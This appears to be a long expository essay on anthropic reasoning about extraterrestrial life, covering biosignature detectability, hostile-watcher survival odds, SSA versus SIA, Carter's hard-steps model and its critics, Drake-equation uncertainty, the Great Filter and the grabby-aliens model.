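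Other estimates of how long Earth's life has been detectable vary. *The Detectability of Earth's Biosignatures Across Time* (2018) finds that unambiguous signs have been detectable for about a quarter of Earth's history, or a little over a billion years. *How to Characterize Habitable Worlds and Signs of Life* (2019) holds that oxygen or ozone became detectable together with methane about 2.3 billion years ago. *Earth as an Exoplanet* (2018) finds strong oxygen features through essentially all of the last 500 million years or so, but probably weak ones during much of the 2 billion years before that. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) leaves open the possibility that Earth's life became detectable only recently in geological terms.

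Most of these estimates are based on instruments that humans have or might soon build. An older civilisation could have better ones, so five hundred million years is a cautious estimate of how long life on Earth has been detectable.

*Reworking the SETI Paradox* (Cortellesi, 2020) defends sending messages to the stars. It argues that any nearby civilisation bent on destroying its rivals has had plenty of time to find Earth and act, so a message adds no special risk. The forum post *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* likewise claims that anyone able to harm us almost certainly already knows that Earth has life.

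### Attacks on life and attacks on technology

Suppose that once hostile watchers can detect a certain kind of target, they strike it at a constant rate, and that a strike leaves no survivors. The chance of surviving t years after becoming detectable is then e^(−rate × t). The rates below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| What provokes a strike | Visible for | Average time between strikes | Chance of surviving so far |
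|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 500 million years | 100 million years | 0.7% |
| Life | 500 million years | 1 billion years | 61% |
| Technology | 100 years | 1,000 years | 90% |
| Technology | 100 years | 50 years | 14% |

If there are no hostile watchers, the chance that Earth has escaped attack by them is 100%. By Bayes' rule, a reasoner who began with 10% credence in watchers who attack life every 100 million years on average should lower it to less than 0.1%. A reasoner who began with 10% credence in watchers who attack technology every 1,000 years on average should lower it only to about 9%. At the 5% significance level, survival rules out attacks on life more frequent than one per 167 million years, but rules out attacks on technology only if they are more frequent than one per 33 years.

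Even the figures for technology overstate our safety unless the watchers are close. A radio signal that left Earth 100 years ago could have drawn an attack by now only from within 50 light-years, even if the attack travelled at the speed of light. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so most watchers in it could not yet have seen our technology, let alone responded to it. For signs of life, this delay is trivial compared with 500 million years.

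The low survival figure for attacks on life assumes that the watchers have been within range all along. If they arrived a million years ago and strike once every 100 million years on average, the chance that Earth has escaped so far is 99%. The figure also assumes that their attacks succeed. Attacks that left survivors might look like mass extinctions in the fossil record, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 of those in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Asteroids and volcanoes caused at least some of them, so if failed attacks left such traces, they cannot have been common either.

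The calculation so far does not correct for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived. The human extinction study has a correction for this selection effect, which assumes here that observers arise through a single, very improbable chance event. Applied to attacks on life, it changes the likelihood of survival to (1 + rate × t) × e^(−rate × t). This raises the 0.7% to about 4% and reduces the evidence against these watchers from about 150 to 1 to about 25 to 1. If the anthropic shadow is complete, as Ćirković holds for events that nobody could survive, the likelihood is 100% and survival is no evidence against them.

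Cortellesi considers the objection that only intelligent or technological life would provoke an attack. He answers that biosignatures reliably precede technology, so Earth may already be a target for a hostile civilisation. But biosignatures would give such a civilisation a reason to watch Earth, not necessarily to strike before technology appeared. Watchers waiting for technology would have left the biosphere alone for 500 million years, which is what we observe. The dark forest hypothesis is the conjecture that civilisations stay silent because those that others notice get destroyed. Earth's record is hard to reconcile with frequent attacks on life, but it is little evidence against a version of the hypothesis in which only technology provokes an attack.

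We can learn even less from Earth's survival about watchers who would respond only to advanced AI. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* describes hypothetical aliens who already observe us in secret and would be unlikely to let us build an AI that could consume the galaxy. If they act only once an AI passes some threshold, and nothing on Earth has passed it, then our survival so far is equally likely with or without them. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, whether or not the anthropic shadow is real.

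Neither published bound covers this case. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only with certain technologies, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their bound to risks that have stayed constant or declined. An AI approaching the threshold therefore could not infer from Earth's long survival how such watchers would respond to it.

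## What one's own existence says about life elsewhere

Earth's survival limits our estimates of how often hostile watchers attack, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone is out there. Some authors treat our own existence as evidence for a universe full of observers. Others use the dates at which life and intelligence appeared on Earth to estimate how often they appear elsewhere. According to the best-known argument of this kind, intelligence is extremely rare.

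### Existence as evidence for a populous universe

Our existence rules out any theory on which there are no observers, and under SSA it does little more. Suppose a theory gives intelligent life a chance of 1 in 10^30 per planet. If the universe has 10^22 planets, observers would almost certainly never have appeared, so our existence is strong evidence against the theory. But if there are 10^40 planets, the theory predicts about ten billion inhabited ones, and the bare fact that someone exists is no evidence against it.

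SIA goes further and favours ten billion inhabited planets over one. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) defends this with a version of the two-world example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people on heads or 1,000 on tails. Before you learn which of them you are, your credence in tails should be 50% under SSA and about 99% under SIA.

Olum compares two experiments. In the first, an experimenter flips a coin and draws subjects at random from a large pool, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If she draws you, that is evidence for tails, by 100 to 1. In the second, she has decided in advance to include you however the coin lands, so your inclusion is not evidence either way. Only a few of the thousand subjects on tails could have had such a guarantee, whereas everyone God creates is in the same position and can reason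 the same way. Olum concludes that existing is like being drawn at random.

He adds that SSA has an odd discontinuity. If tails produces ten billion people and heads produces a smaller number N, credence in heads under SIA falls smoothly towards zero as N shrinks. Under SSA it stays at 1/2 down to N = 1, then drops to zero at N = 0.

If we replace the two sides of the coin with two theories about how easily life starts, SIA favours the theory on which life starts more often.

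### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković reply with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2, which they consider equally plausible. The universe contains 10^24 observers if T1 is true and 10^36 if T2 is true. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes T2 a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of SIA.

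Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally likely. He points out that if everyone agreed on a single theory with many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, we should be nearly certain that we live in a large one. He thinks we should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones.

He also suggests that the theories may not start out equally likely. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you probably refuse. You would still refuse if he offered $10 million, so your credence that he will pay must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Perhaps our credence in a theory should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. T2 would then start out a trillion times less likely than T1, and SIA would only make the two equally likely.

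Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy tenuous. Scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, not theories with less matter or space, and cosmologists readily accept an enormous universe. Bostrom and Ćirković also construct a second case that the penalty on size cannot resolve. Theories T3 and T4 imply universes of the same size, but observers are a trillion times denser on T4. The physicists offer the philosopher a bet in which he wins $1,000 if the experiment favours T4 and loses $10,000 if it favours T3. He accepts, and the experiment favours T3.

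The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so its result shifts the odds by about a million to one towards T3. But SIA had put the odds at a trillion to one for T4, so they are still a million to one for T4, and the philosopher is willing to bet again. Olum could avoid this by penalising theories for the number of observers instead of the size of the universe, but that would cancel SIA.

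In *How to Select Observers*, Garisto (2020) traces disputes of this kind to how the observer is selected. Suppose a prison has one block with two cells and another with six, all occupied. A prisoner in a cell numbered 2 should think each block equally likely, since each has one such cell. But if someone picks a block at random, and then picks at random a prisoner within it who turns out to be in cell 2, the odds are 3 to 1 that the block is the small one. SIA's weighting is right in the first case and wrong in the second. Garisto considers it wrong for mutually exclusive theories too, and calls SIA a "kludge factor".

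This is the weak point in Olum's comparison with a single theory of many universes. Those universes all exist, as both cell blocks do, but at most one of T1 and T2 is true. Weighting T1 and T2 as we would those universes requires a further argument, such as Olum's claim that existing is like being drawn from a pool, which his opponents reject.

SIA can also reduce the value of evidence about where life occurs. Olum discusses Leslie's example of a theory that planets form only in a special region of the galaxy, where stars orbit at the same rate as the spiral arms. The Sun is in that region, which looks like good support for the theory. Suppose the rival theory, with planets everywhere, implies 100 times as many observers. Under SIA, the rival starts with odds of 100 to 1 in its favor, and learning that we are in the special region only brings the odds back to even. Olum admits that this is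 counterintuitive, but he accepts it.

### Many observers, none within reach

Even if the philosopher is right, he has learned very little about whether he has neighbours. In the second case, both theories make civilisations so sparse that there is almost certainly no other within our horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. Suppose the chance of another civilisation in that region is 1 in 10^18 on T3 and 1 in a million on T4. If the two theories start out equally likely, the overall chance is about 1 in 2 million, and it rises to 1 in a million once the philosopher is sure of T4. The argument favours T4 by a trillion to one but only doubles the chance of a neighbour, because a neighbour was improbable on both theories.

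In the first case the gain could be zero, because if T2 describes a universe that is larger than T1's but no more densely populated, all the extra observers are too far away to watch us. Under SIA, a theory can gain credence just by describing a universe with more room for observers. Bostrom argued in a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, that SIA makes it certain that the universe is infinite if infinite universes are possible. In an infinite universe, life could be as rare as one planet per trillion galaxies and there would still be infinitely many observers. Olum makes a similar point when he asks why we do not live in a galaxy full of intelligent species. He suggests that the total number of observers may depend more on the amount of space created in the early universe than on the number of species per galaxy.

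SIA also counts only observers who share our evidence. For humans, these are people on young planets who have recently begun to search the sky and have found nobody. They cannot watch Earth. The most likely watchers are much older civilisations, which SIA supports only indirectly, to the extent that theories predicting many civilisations at our stage also predict many that survive and spread.

If the reference class includes all observers, SSA can even count against older civilisations. Olum notes that, on this view, we should expect to be in a long-lived civilisation if there are many with different lifespans. Suppose that 1% of civilisations eventually have 10^20 members and the rest stop at 10^11. Only about one observer in ten million is then among the first 10^11 members of their civilisation, as we are. Being this early would be strong evidence against large civilisations, including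 any too far away ever to affect us. Olum finds it very strange that such remote regions should matter. Bostrom and Ćirković avoid this result by allowing the reference class to vary with the observer's situation. Under SIA, a civilisation's later growth makes no difference.

### How much an early start shows

As in the telepathic survey, every observer who evolved will find that life arose on its own planet, however rare life is. When life arose is more informative. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) put the first oceans at 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago and the earliest evidence of life at 4.1 to 3.5 billion. They expect the brightening Sun to make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years.

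In round figures from these ranges, life began 0.4 billion years after the oceans formed, in a habitable window of 5.3 billion years. If life starts quickly on planets like Earth, such an early date is close to certain. If it typically takes far longer than the window, then on the few planets where it does start, it is about equally likely to start at any time in the window. The chance that it starts in the first 0.4 billion years is then 0.4/5.3, or about 7.5%. The early date therefore favours the hypothesis that life starts quickly by about 13 to 1.

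This assumes that observers could have appeared however late life began. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains why that may be wrong. If the later steps in evolution are slow, observers can exist only where life began early enough to leave time for them. For example, if evolution always takes 3.9 billion years to get from the first cell to an observer, life had to begin in the first 1.4 billion years. The chance that it began within the first 0.4 billion then rises to 29%, even if life is extremely rare, so the early date favours the view that life starts easily by only 3.5 to 1.

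A factor between 3 and 13 is real evidence, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about the chemistry. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of life arising on a planet span 100 orders of magnitude. In 2012, the astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner corrected for the selection effect in a Bayesian analysis and found that an early start is consistent with life being rare, provided one does not assume the rate's order of magnitude beforehand. The astronomer David Kipping later jointly analysed when life and intelligence appeared. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* describes his analysis as narrowing the uncertainty without removing it.

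### Carter's hard steps

Intelligence, unlike life, appeared late on Earth, and Carter argued in 1983 that this is evidence that intelligence is rare. The Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years, and observers appeared on Earth after about 5 billion. Carter assumed that the evolution of intelligence and the burning of a star are unrelated, so he considered it unlikely that their typical timescales would be about equal. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have expected to find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it usually takes much longer, so most planets never produce it. On the few that do, it must appear before the star fails, and is likely to appear after much of that time has passed.

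Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, restates the mathematics. Suppose evolution has to pass through n hard steps, meaning random events that each typically take much longer than the habitable window T. If step i takes τᵢ on average, the chance that it happens within a time t, once it has become possible, is:

P(step i within t) = 1 − e^(−t/τᵢ) ≈ t/τᵢ

The approximation holds because t is much smaller than τᵢ. The chance that all n steps are complete by time t is therefore proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete the steps before the window closes, the chance that they have done so by time t is:

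P(last step by t | last step by T) = t^n / T^n = (t/T)^n

The probability density of the last step's date is the derivative of this, n × t^(n−1) / T^n. Multiplying by t and integrating from 0 to T gives the average date:

average date of last step = n/(n+1) × T

More generally, step r falls on average at r/(n+1) of the window. The dates are distributed like n darts thrown at random at a timeline and then numbered from left to right. The darts divide the line into n + 1 parts of equal average length, and the last part is the time left after observers appear.

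The result doesn't depend on the times τᵢ, so the successful planets would have nearly the same history whether a step typically takes ten times the window or a trillion times. We therefore can't use the formula to find out how improbable a hard step is.

*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that Carter treats the steps as independent, although each may be possible only after the one before it. Requiring an order lowers the chance of success. If five steps each take ten times the window, the chance falls from about 1 in 100,000 to less than 1 in 10 million. As Carter notes, the average date of the last step stays the same.

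### Fitting the steps to Earth

If 5 billion years have passed and 5 billion remain, the formula gives n = 1 hard step. Carter originally proposed one or two, the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. Later climate models suggested that Earth will become too hot in about 1 billion years, so we have used about five-sixths of the window, which gives n = 5. Carter now considers values from 4 to 8 plausible, with the best fit at 5, or at 6 if life began on Mars.

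For six steps, he uses a list of major transitions from the palaeontologist William Schopf. The table compares their dates with the average dates the formula gives for a window that opened 4.6 billion years ago and will close 1 billion years from now.

| Step | Date in the fossil record (billion years ago) | Average date for six hard steps (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | before 3.5 | 3.8 |
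| Photosynthesising bacteria | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Cells with nuclei | 2.5 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Large animals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Civilisation | now | 0.2 billion years from now |

The match is close, but the model allows so much scatter that other numbers of hard steps fit too. With only one hard step, observers would have a 17% chance of arriving in the last sixth of the window. With twelve, they would have an 11% chance of arriving as early as we did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one analysis in which models with up to 12 steps remain within the 95% confidence interval.

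Life's early start is weaker evidence that life is easy if there are several hard steps. With five hard steps, the first would fall within the first 0.4 billion years of a 5.3-billion-year window about 32% of the time, so an early date favours easy life by only about 3 to 1.

### What the priors contribute

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fix four transitions (the origin of life, of cells with nuclei, of sexual reproduction and of intelligence) and use their dates to estimate how long each would typically take. As in the study of human extinction, they correct for selection, here by dividing the likelihood of the dates by the probability that all four transitions happen before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

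They use a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude of the waiting time the same probability. The alternatives make strong assumptions. If the waiting time could range from 10^−10 to 10^10 billion years, a uniform prior on the time gives at least 90% probability to values near the top of the range, and a uniform prior on the rate does the same for values near the bottom. Their lower limit is 10^−14 billion years, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide. They find an upper limit much harder to set, because the wait could be astronomically long if the first working cell needed a rare combination of parts. For example, a protein of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, and a random search through them would take vastly longer than the age of the universe.

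They conclude that the expected transition times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. For priors they consider reasonable, there is a substantial probability that intelligence arises on fewer than 1 in 10^24 habitable planets. At that rate, we could easily be alone in the observable universe.

The dates alone do not support such extreme figures. They count against very short waiting times, because a quick transition would not have taken a billion years. But as the waiting times increase, the corrected likelihood approaches a positive constant, n!/L^n for n steps and a window of length L. Beyond a few billion years, the dates therefore leave the prior's weighting of each order of magnitude unchanged. For a single slow step, if the prior has an upper limit of 10^100 billion years, about half the final probability lies above 10^50 billion years. If the limit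 is 1,000 billion years, the median is only about 30 billion years.

The conclusion also depends on which anthropic rule we use. The division removes planets where the steps failed, which is appropriate under SSA if the universe is large enough to contain observers whether the steps are easy or hard. Under SIA, we would multiply by the expected number of planets with observers in our position, which cancels the division. For example, with a window of 5.3 billion years, the likelihoods for average waits of 10 billion and 1,000 billion years for each of the four transitions differ by about 1% after the division. Under SIA, the same dates favour the shorter waits by about 65 million to 1. A reasoner who accepts SIA should therefore doubt that the steps are extremely hard, unless our failure to detect other civilizations gives a reason to think so.

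One testable prediction from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues is that planets of M dwarfs, small red stars that last much longer than the Sun, are uninhabitable. If such planets were habitable, we should expect to find ourselves on one, because the chance of completing n hard steps in time T grows as T^n. With five steps, a window ten times as long makes success 100,000 times more likely. They also list what would overturn their main result: very conservative priors, much earlier dates for the transitions, evidence that a transition happened more than once, or a model that explains the long delays without rare events.

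### A history without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose a model of that last kind in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for calling each one improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but the researchers offer other explanations for that.

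An evolutionary step that seems unique may have happened several times and left only one surviving lineage. Almost all plants and algae descend from one ancient cell that took in a photosynthesising bacterium, and biologists long treated this event as unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If such a small group had died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know from fossils that there had been a second origin.

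The first success may also have prevented others. Once one group of bacteria could produce oxygen by photosynthesis, it may have outcompeted any others before they had fully evolved the ability. The oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life first arose, making a second origin of life much harder even if the first had been easy.

This leaves the question of why humans appeared so late. Carter had written that a long delay was hard to explain if evolution is fast. Mills and colleagues answer that the environment had to change first. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air reliably reached this only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also need some oxygen, which the atmosphere lacked for roughly the first half of that history.

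If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and closes in a billion years, we appeared about 29% of the way through it. That is not late, and it requires no hard step within the window. The regular spacing of the five candidates, which Mills and colleagues count in favour of Carter's model, is weaker support than it seems. The gaps between them are all at least half a billion years long, but if five hard steps fell at random in a window of 5.6 billion years, all the gaps would be that long only about 11% of the time.

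Carter had considered the oxygen argument in 2007 and replied that life itself produced the oxygen, so its rise may have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues think that once photosynthesis existed, oxygen was bound to accumulate eventually, though estimates of how long this first took range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. They acknowledge that if the rise was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model with geological steps would remain viable. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, and they say nobody knows whether Earth's development was fast, slow or typical for an inhabited planet.

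Under their alternative, we can no longer infer from our late arrival that intelligence is rare, since a slow geological process could explain the same dates. But the alternative doesn't show that intelligence is common, which would also require many planets to start with conditions like Earth's.

Telescopes could help decide between these possibilities by measuring the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If the hard step is photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen, many planets should resemble the early Earth and very few should have oxygen-rich air. If there are no hard steps, all the stages of Earth's history should be common, with the oldest planets furthest along. In that case, Mills and colleagues also expect detectable signs of technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

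## What the absence of visible civilisations shows

Astronomers have found no accepted sign of technology beyond Earth. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even a modest chance of intelligence around each one would give it many civilisations. They would also have had time to spread, since most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around 10 million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

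How much an AI can infer about watchers from the absence of visible civilisations depends on which civilisations we would have noticed by now, and on whether observers like us could have existed where other civilisations were visible.

### What searches have ruled out

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) collects the limits on how far away we could detect a civilisation's signals. Instruments like ours could pick up the ordinary radio emissions of a civilisation like ours from about 59 light-years away. Only a few thousand stars are that close. They could detect a powerful deliberate transmission, such as the message humans sent from the Arecibo telescope, from somewhere between 100 and 4,800 light-years away, and a strong pulse of light from about 200. Surveys of the whole sky may be much less sensitive.

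Larger projects would be visible from much farther away. An infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a few in which one could have been using 50%. There is also no sign that anyone has ever settled the solar system.

The silence is therefore good evidence against galaxy-wide engineering in our part of the universe, and against settlers who would have reached us by now. It is very weak evidence against a civilisation like ours 1,000 light-years away, and even weaker against one that only watches, since a watcher can study Earth with telescopes and send nothing.

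### The Great Filter

Something stops nearly all lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson called it the Great Filter in the 1990s. Suppose a region has M habitable planets. Let e be the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and l the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread. Then:

expected number of spreading civilisations = M × e × l

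If M is 10 billion, an empty region suggests that e × l is not much more than 1 in 10 billion, but it doesn't show which factor is small. Perhaps only one planet in 10 billion gets as far as we have, and spreading is easy after that. In the terms of *The Great Filter*, that would be an early filter. Or perhaps civilisations like ours are common and almost none get any further. That would be a late filter, and our own chances of getting further would be poor.

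A late filter would have to be extremely reliable. If a million civilisations had reached our stage and 99% had destroyed themselves, the other 10,000 could still have filled the galaxy. An AI that replaces its makers is also a poor candidate for the filter, because it might spread in their place. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, considers it likely that an AI with goals unlike ours would colonise space too.

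### Why best guesses produce a paradox

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the silence seems paradoxical only because people multiply single best guesses as if they were certain of them. In their toy example, the chance of intelligence arising at a star is the product of nine factors. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the average, 0.1, for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

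If we instead draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but much of that average comes from a minority of draws with very high numbers. The median is only about nine, and in many draws a few low factors bring the expected number below one.

The real calculation uses the Drake equation:

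N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. R* is the yearly rate of star formation, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per system with planets. The next three factors are the fractions of habitable planets that develop life, of planets with life that develop intelligence, and of intelligent species that become detectable. L is how many years they stay detectable.

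Sandberg and colleagues accounted for uncertainty in this equation in two ways. In one, they collected the values that earlier authors had used for each factor and combined them at random. The median number of civilisations, N, was 100, but N was below 1 in 30% of the combinations, and in 10% it was so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

In the other analysis, they estimate the uncertainty in each factor from the science. The origin of life contributes most of it. They write f_l as 1 − e^(−r), where r is the expected number of times life starts on a habitable planet. They centre r on 1, which is generous, but give it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This implies about a one in three chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in 10^22. The average for N is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The probability that we are alone is 52% for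 the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, before we account for the silence.

The table shows how different kinds of silence change these figures.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 randomly chosen stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
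| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening for signals has hardly changed the estimate. The absence of settlers has changed it a lot, but that change depends on whether civilisations usually settle the galaxy and whether we would notice if they had. If there were a 10% chance that we would have missed them for some systematic reason, the 99.6% figure would fall to about 90%.

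The silence is also evidence about where the filter lies. It most reduces our estimates of the factors we were most uncertain about. In this model, different kinds of silence lower the median for f_l by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, and the median for L by a factor of at most about 2. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably behind us and that the silence gives little reason to expect our own extinction. They say this would change if our uncertainty about the early factors shrank to less than about 7 orders of magnitude.

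As with the estimates based on hard steps, the result depends mostly on the very wide prior for the origin of life. But moving the centre of that prior up by 10 orders of magnitude makes little difference, and with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is still 41%.

### A sky seen only from empty regions

The last row of the table treats the absence of settlers as an observation that could have turned out otherwise. But that observation is subject to a selection effect, because an expanding civilisation (one that spreads through space and visibly changes what it occupies) leaves no untouched planets where new observers could evolve independently. If such civilisations had filled 90% of the universe, new observers would evolve only in the other 10%, and all of them would find their own region empty.

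If we use SSA with a reference class of civilisations at our stage in unfilled galaxies, every member finds its galaxy unfilled. The observation is then no evidence about how common expansion is, and the jump to 99.6% disappears. Under SIA the observation is evidence, because expansion elsewhere reduces the number of places where someone like us could have evolved.

Elsewhere in the sky, we might see expanding civilisations that have not reached us yet. Suppose one began T years ago and spreads at a speed v, expressed as a fraction of the speed of light. We can see it if it started within T light-years of us, and it would already be here if it started within v × T light-years. Since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, the civilisation would already have reached us from a fraction v³ of the starting points within view, and would be visible in the distance only from the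 remaining 1 − v³.

If civilisations start evenly across space and time and expand at half the speed of light, 87.5% of those whose light has had time to reach us would not have arrived yet. That share falls to 27% at 90% of the speed of light and 3% at 99%. Seeing no civilisations is therefore strong evidence against slow expansion but weak evidence against very fast expansion, which would give almost no warning before it arrived.

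### Fitting a model of expanding civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues build a model of the universe on this effect. The model's expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", arise at random places, spread in all directions at the same speed, visibly change what they occupy, and stop only where they meet each other.

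Hanson and colleagues propose their model to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. If intelligence requires several hard steps, it should mostly arise far in the future, on planets that stay habitable for a very long time. With six hard steps, humans are in roughly the earliest tenth of all arrivals even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. In their model, expanding civilisations will soon occupy all the space, so any civilisation that evolves independently has to do so before then.

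The chance that an expanding civilisation has started in a given small region by time t, if no other has arrived first, is:

P(start by t) = (t/k)^n

The model has only three parameters, which are the power n, the timescale k and the speed of expansion s.

The power n comes from the number of hard steps in Earth's history. By Carter's rule, if e hard steps occur in a window of 5.4 billion years, the average gap is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Using Earth's remaining habitable time of about 1.1 billion years as the gap gives e = 3.9, and using the roughly 0.4 billion years life took to appear gives e = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for n and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

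The timescale k is estimated from today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. The estimate assumes that humans have some chance of starting to expand within the next 10 million years, and it treats our date as a random draw from the dates at which expanding civilisations begin. It doesn't depend on whether we actually expand. The paper compares this to judging a planet's gravity by how high you could probably jump, without actually jumping.

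We can estimate s, the speed at which civilisations expand, from the fact that we see none. On average, when a new expanding civilisation begins, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, most new civilisations would see them as discs much larger than the full Moon. Since we see no such discs, speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly, and the paper concludes that the true speed is more than half that of light.

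With these values, expanding civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's galaxy density, this puts their starting points typically about 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart. If our descendants expand too, they should meet one of these civilisations in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Such civilisations are too far away to be watching us. In the scenario where n = 6 and civilisations spread at half the speed of light, the middle half of the meeting times runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, this puts the nearest frontier 0.5 to 2.2 billion light-years away, so no light from human history has reached it.

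The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can be, if each has some chance of becoming an expanding one. With n = 6, we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each expanding one. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio has to exceed 10 million, even if each lasts a million years. Someone who thinks humanity has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of expanding should therefore doubt that anyone else is in the galaxy.

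### Weak points in the model

In that same scenario, at least three-quarters of newcomers would already see another expanding civilisation when they arrive, so an empty sky like ours would be unusual. In the paper's other worked scenario, where n = 12 and civilisations expand at three-quarters of the speed of light, at least a quarter of newcomers would see none. The empty sky is evidence of fast expansion only if expanding civilisations exist, since their complete absence would explain it just as well.

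The main evidence that these civilisations exist is our early arrival, which is disputed. The history without hard steps that Mills and colleagues propose would remove the basis for n, the assumed number of hard steps. The evidence would also be weaker if planets of small, long-lived stars turned out to be uninhabitable, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict. Hanson and colleagues answer that almost all such stars would have to be excluded to explain away our earliness, and that the usual reasons for excluding them assume life must follow the path it took on Earth. Many of those reasons would not apply to planets covered by oceans.

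Another objection concerns the model's use of our date. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that this implicitly assumes SSA, and it also reworks the model under SIA and a decision-theoretic approach. The physicist S. Jay Olson used SSA similarly in earlier work, and he lists its drawbacks in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*. The calculation depends on how often life will arise in the extremely distant future, where our models are least reliable. It also oddly implies that if the early universe was more hostile to life, we should expect to see more civilisations today.

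The model is not evidence against hidden watchers either, because it assumes that expanding civilisations change how their territory looks. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that these changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed. If so, we could not use the empty sky to estimate how fast civilisations expand, and astronomers might find long, faint circular borders if they looked for them.

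### A late filter from our own existence

In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) combines the absence of visible civilisations with SIA and reaches the opposite conclusion to Sandberg and colleagues about where the filter lies.

Suppose the galaxy contains one civilisation at our stage if the filter is early, and 1,000 if it is late, none of which ever expands. The sky looks the same either way, so the silence does not favour either hypothesis. But SIA multiplies the odds of a late filter by 1,000, because a late filter implies 1,000 times as many observers in our position. A reasoner who began with 1% credence in the late filter would move from odds of 1:99 to 1,000:99, a credence of 91%.

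The argument still depends on the absence of visible civilisations. SIA alone would equally support a galaxy in which 1,000 civilisations reach our stage and then all expand, but we can reject that hypothesis because we would have seen them.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* explains that the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues leaves so much room for an early filter that silence alone can't be strong evidence for a late one. Under SIA, however, our existence is overwhelming evidence against a very large early filter. The calculation doesn't use our existence as evidence in this way, so a reasoner who accepts SIA can't adopt its probabilities unchanged.

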